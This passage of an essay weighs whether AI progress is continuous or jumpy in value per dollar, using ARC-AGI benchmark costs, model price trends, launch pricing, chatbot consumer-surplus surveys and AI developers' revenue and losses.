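| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | about 4,500 |

The cost of scoring near 90% fell more than 200,000-fold in nineteen months, halving about every 33 days. The fast gun's cost took a year to halve. If the cost of this score fell steadily between the last two dates, a machine that achieves it would have become cheaper than a person in January 2026.

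But a customer didn't have to wait for a score near 90%. Suppose a firm can recognise wrong answers at no cost and pays a person $5 to redo each one. With the o3 on sale in June 2025, each puzzle would have cost the firm $0.50 plus 39% of $5, or about $2.46, half the price of using people alone. Even Grok 3 Mini, which solved only one puzzle in six but cost about a cent per attempt, would have saved it 16%. By July 2026 the firm's cost per puzzle would have fallen to $0.57. The weaker models were worth using before the stronger one became affordable, as Christiano would expect. A firm that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would have had to wait, and would then have faced a much sharper threshold.

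The ARC-AGI-1 results therefore favour continuity, though there is no real market for solutions to these puzzles. OpenAI had also trained the preview on most of the public practice puzzles, and some of the later fall in cost may come from developers getting better at this kind of problem. The jump in December 2024 was larger for language models than for software in general, because a combination of cheap programs from a public contest could already score 81% on a similar set of puzzles.

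Solving puzzles from the harder ARC-AGI-2 was also expensive at first and became cheap within months. The version of o3 that OpenAI sold scored 2.9%, at $2.52 per puzzle. By December 2025, the best result in ARC Prize's annual review was 54%, at $30 per puzzle. The following July, DeepSeek's model scored 61.4%, at four cents per puzzle.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3, which puts AI agents into games they have never played, looks much more like a jump. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.8% on 9 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30% on 24 July, and GPT-6 at 99.95% on 2 September. The cost of the test rose far less than the score. An earlier Anthropic model scored 1.5% for about $10,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the strongest version of GPT-6 scored 99.9% for $19,000, which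 is about 35 times as many points per dollar as the earlier Anthropic model.

Part of this gain came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and determines what it can carry over from one step to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the testers' standard harness. A harness that preserved the model's earlier reasoning raised the score to 99.9% and lowered the cost. Points per dollar more than doubled with the same model, which is a small example of a new idea making something cheaper all at once.

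Still, a large rise in points per dollar isn't necessarily a jump in the best value available, because people can play the games too. The test of the earlier Anthropic model used 55 games. If GPT-6 Astra played the same number, each game cost about $345, and many people would play one for less. A customer who wanted the games played would then have done better to keep hiring people. On this reading, the ARC-AGI-3 results show a jump in performance, which both cases predict, but aren't evidence for either case on value per dollar.

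### How fast prices fall

Broader data confirm that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper quickly. Epoch AI tracked models on six tests over three years and found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. At other levels of performance, the price fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year, though the fastest falls were too recent to know whether they would last. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from researchers at MIT, reports a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold per year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. But running the newest frontier models on such tests became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year.

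These two trends are consistent if buyers and developers keep spending more to reach new levels of performance while the levels already reached get cheaper. Prices per token (a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word) follow the same pattern. Du (2026) found that they halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. The prices of the most capable models follow no clear trend, because models that reason at length cost on average 31.5 times as much as models that don't. Models in the cheaper classes also improve from year to year, so the price of a fixed level of performance falls faster than the price per token.

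New capabilities are expensive at first, which favours continuity, but their prices then fall quickly, which makes any delay in adopting them matter more. When a price falls 40-fold per year, a buyer who starts using a model six months after it became worth its price immediately gets about six times the value per dollar. In the gun example, a threshold had to go unnoticed for more than two and a half years to produce a jump of that size.

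At the rate AI prices have been falling, a sixfold gain takes only six months. An office where people had done the work, becoming 1% more productive each year, would have needed about 185 years to make the same gain.

### What sellers charge for a better model

A seller without rivals would raise its price until buyers gained nothing from a better model. Recent launches look quite different.

| New model | Predecessor | Change in price | Change in performance |
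|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.1 | 40% more per token | 17.6% to 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (July 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Flash (April 2026) | None | 40 to 50 on an index of capability |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | None per token, about 40% more per task | 56 to 59 on the same index |

OpenAI raised its price by 40% with GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that the company justified the increase by the model's performance and argued that it would need fewer tokens for complex tasks. The model's score on ARC-AGI-2 tripled. If that also tripled its value to some buyers, they kept most of the gain.

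The price per token can mislead customers about how much a model costs to use. Google charged the same per token for Gemini 3.8 Flash as for the previous version, but customers' bills increased because the new model used more tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found that it produced 30% more text per task and took more turns in tests where it acted as an agent.

DeepSeek's July release comes closest to a sudden gain for buyers. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated the new model within a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at about 60% less per task, even after OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on the same day. If Luna at its old price had been the cheapest model of this quality, the cost of a task at that level fell to about a twelfth in one day. That drop amounts to about thirteen months of progress at the 10-fold annual decline in *The Price of Progress*, far less than the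 ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

The most capable models are still very expensive. According to Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, the DeepSeek model may have offered the best value for its intelligence at the time, at about three cents per task. Luna scored one point higher for about seven cents, but models that beat DeepSeek's by more cost between $0.40 and $3. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored nine points higher and cost $1.54, about 55 times as much as DeepSeek's model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $2.03 for Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks later and did better on several tests.

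Sellers can evidently charge a large premium for having the leading model, but rivals reduce it within weeks or months. This counts against the claim that producers capture all the surplus. It isn't evidence for or against jumps in value per dollar, because index scores and prices don't measure how much more useful the better model was to its buyers.

Claude Mythos Preview favours neither side. It could have been a better test, since Epoch AI's review found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, though not clearly in its ability to find them. But Anthropic chose who could use the model and offered them free use, so its price is weak evidence of what the capability was worth. A seven-month lead is also small on AI Impacts' scale.

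### What users gain

The best estimate of the value buyers get from AI comes from a survey of Americans who use AI chatbots. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,500 users in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026 whether they would give up all such tools for a month for money. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

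The share of people who refuse an offer shows how many users value the tools at more than that amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a demand curve to these shares and took the area under it, up to $500, as the average value. They multiplied this average by the number of users and by twelve months.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compensation per month | $98 | $124.50 |
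| Median compensation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The average is about eleven times the median, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total. If every user valued the tools at the median, the surplus in 2026 would be only about $16 billion. But 12% of respondents refused even $500, so capping values there may have made the total too low.

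The survey also asked for the least people would accept to give the tools up, which is often more than they would pay to get them. That is a reasonable way to value something people already have, but it doesn't measure how much a seller could charge. The offers were hypothetical, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any resulting bias probably affected both surveys, which makes the increase more reliable than the level.

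They compare the surplus with consumer revenue of $14.2 billion for 2025. On these figures, sellers collected about 11% of the total value (revenue plus surplus) in 2025. The comparison is loose, because the $14.2 billion is the research firm Gartner's July 2025 forecast of worldwide spending, while the surplus covers only the United States. Revenue has also grown a lot since. OpenAI's annualised revenue alone was about $50 billion in late November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Even if all of that had come from American consumers, it would have been only 23% of the total value. If the survey is roughly right, producers are far from capturing all the surplus from chatbots.

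Competition is a likely reason. The survey asked people to give up every chatbot, but a single company can take away only its own. Respondents used 2.6 chatbots on average, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued access. A user who would want $124 to give up all chatbots might pay very little to keep a particular one when a similar one is free.

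The rise in surplus isn't clear evidence of a jump in value. The average value grew by 27% in eight months and the number of users by 17%. The median grew much faster, and an earlier survey of 502 people had put it at $0.52 in December 2024. Many ordinary users may have crossed a threshold at which chatbots became worth having, but three surveys can't distinguish a sudden change from a steep and steady one. Three quarters of the users in 2026 had no paid subscription, so their value per dollar of price is undefined, and their value can only be usefully compared with total cost.

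Businesses that buy AI may not do as well as consumers. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country whose firms buy AI from a foreign company with market power. The company can charge a usage fee, which raises the cost of each unit a firm produces, and an access fee, which reduces the number of firms that enter the market. A monopolist typically charges both. If a regulator caps only one, the monopolist raises the other and recovers part of the loss.

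The usage fee has a limit, because firms can hire people instead. If displaced workers crowd into other jobs and wages there fall from $30 an hour to $20, a seller can't charge more than $20 for AI that does what a worker does in an hour. The most a monopolist can charge therefore depends partly on what displaced workers can earn elsewhere. Athey and Scott Morton show that the country as a whole can lose when productive AI arrives, since workers earn less and the AI company takes the gains abroad. Their model describes a possible future with one dominant seller and isn't evidence that sellers capture the surplus now. Recent price cuts suggest that the market is still competitive.

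### Revenue, losses and investment

Developers are spending far more than they earn. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, or $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

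This looks like rent dissipation, in which rivals spend so much to win a prize that the spending uses up its value. But much of a developer's spending pays for models and computing capacity that will bring in revenue later. Suppose all of OpenAI's spending in the quarter went towards revenue in the same quarter of 2027. If revenue triples again to $30 billion, the company makes a profit of about $9 billion on that spending. If revenue stays at the November rate of $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter, the company loses about $8 billion. The 2026 loss is consistent with either outcome.

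Some of the spending also transfers money without using up resources. If Nvidia sells chips for ten times what they cost to make, as Christiano thought in 2021, a developer that spends $10 billion on them transfers $9 billion to Nvidia and uses $1 billion worth of labour and materials. Even a developer that never recovers its costs may have created a great deal of value for its users, because a loss can come from passing the surplus to customers through low prices as well as from wasting it in a race.

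Future revenue depends on how well AI can replace people. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, calculate what share of spending goes to AI when buyers can choose between AI and human work. If AI's price relative to human work is p and the elasticity of substitution is σ, then with equal preference for both, AI's share is

p^(1−σ) / (1 + p^(1−σ)).

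At equal prices, AI's share of spending is 50%. If AI then becomes ten times cheaper and σ = 2, buyers switch to it so readily that its share rises to 91%. If σ = 0.25, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for programming, its share falls to 15%, because people must still do the rest of the work, which now takes most of the budget. Cheaper AI raises its sellers' share of spending only if σ is above 1. Narayanan and Pace expect σ to rise as models improve, so price cuts could go from lowering sellers' share to raising it. They derive this from assumptions about how capability grows and haven't measured it in markets.

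Investors evidently expect Anthropic to make large profits despite competition. The company raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, and investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If they had expected rivals to compete away every future gain, they would have paid no more for the company than the cost of building another like it. They may be too optimistic, as investors were about the internet in the 1990s.

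Spending on this scale supports one part of the case for continuity, that people invest heavily when they expect a large gain. It is still unclear whether the investment matches the gain. To find out, one would have to add up the costs of all developers, including those that fail, leave out payments that only move money between companies, and compare the total with the value the models provide over their whole period of use.
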